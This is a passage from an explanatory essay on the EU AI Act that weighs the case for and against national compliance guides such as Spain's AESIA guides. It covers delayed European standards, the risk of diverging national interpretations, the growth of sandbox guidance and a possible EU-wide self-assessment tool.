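The AI Act is a regulation, so the same text applies directly in every member state. It is debatable whether each country should publish its own guides to the Act.

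The best argument for national guides is that the European alternatives are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). When that paper was last updated, in October 2026, all but one of the standards were still in development. A company that started testing for bias with Guide 7 in January 2026 had to work around some faulty formulas, but it was better prepared than one that waited. National authorities can also write in their own language and try out methods on local companies. If one country's checklist works well, others can copy it.

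The argument against national guides is that they could bring back the differences between countries that a single regulation is meant to remove. If a German authority decided that the door camera in AESIA's Guide 2 was high-risk after all, a Spanish company that relied on the guide could sell the camera at home, but might need a notified body, new documentation and a different design to sell it in Germany. Small firms would find this hardest, because they can't afford a lawyer in every country.

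The number of guides could also grow. Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and each sandbox could produce its own set of guides. If all 27 countries published as much as Spain, companies would have more than 20,000 pages of guidance to read.

This problem mainly affects passages that interpret the law, such as those on which cameras are high-risk or which incidents a manufacturer must report. Advice on working methods does little harm. A German inspector has no reason to object to a test record because its format comes from Guide 4, and a company can add whatever else the inspector wants to see. The Spanish guides contain both kinds of advice, often on the same page. AESIA could reduce the risk by keeping the checklists and examples and replacing its own interpretations with the Commission's as these are published.

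Companies that sell in several countries can already do something similar. For classification, they should start with the Commission's draft, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls the most informative benchmark available for how authorities will act. They can then use the Spanish guides for the practical work. Where the two disagree, the Commission's reading is safer, even for a company that sells only in Spain, because the Spanish bill would require supervisors to take it into account.

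The tools could also become EU-wide. A 2024 EU funding call asked for a prototype self-assessment tool for small firms, covering conformity assessment, risk management and monitoring after sale, according to Ideal-ist, a network that helps applicants find EU research funding. It is unclear what came of the call. A good shared tool would save a company from filling in Spanish spreadsheets for one authority and a German questionnaire for another.

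It is too early to know whether national guides will divide the market. The duties for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, so no authority can have penalised a company yet for following another country's advice on them. Until then, the lack of European standards is the more immediate problem, and companies are better off with the Spanish guides than without them.
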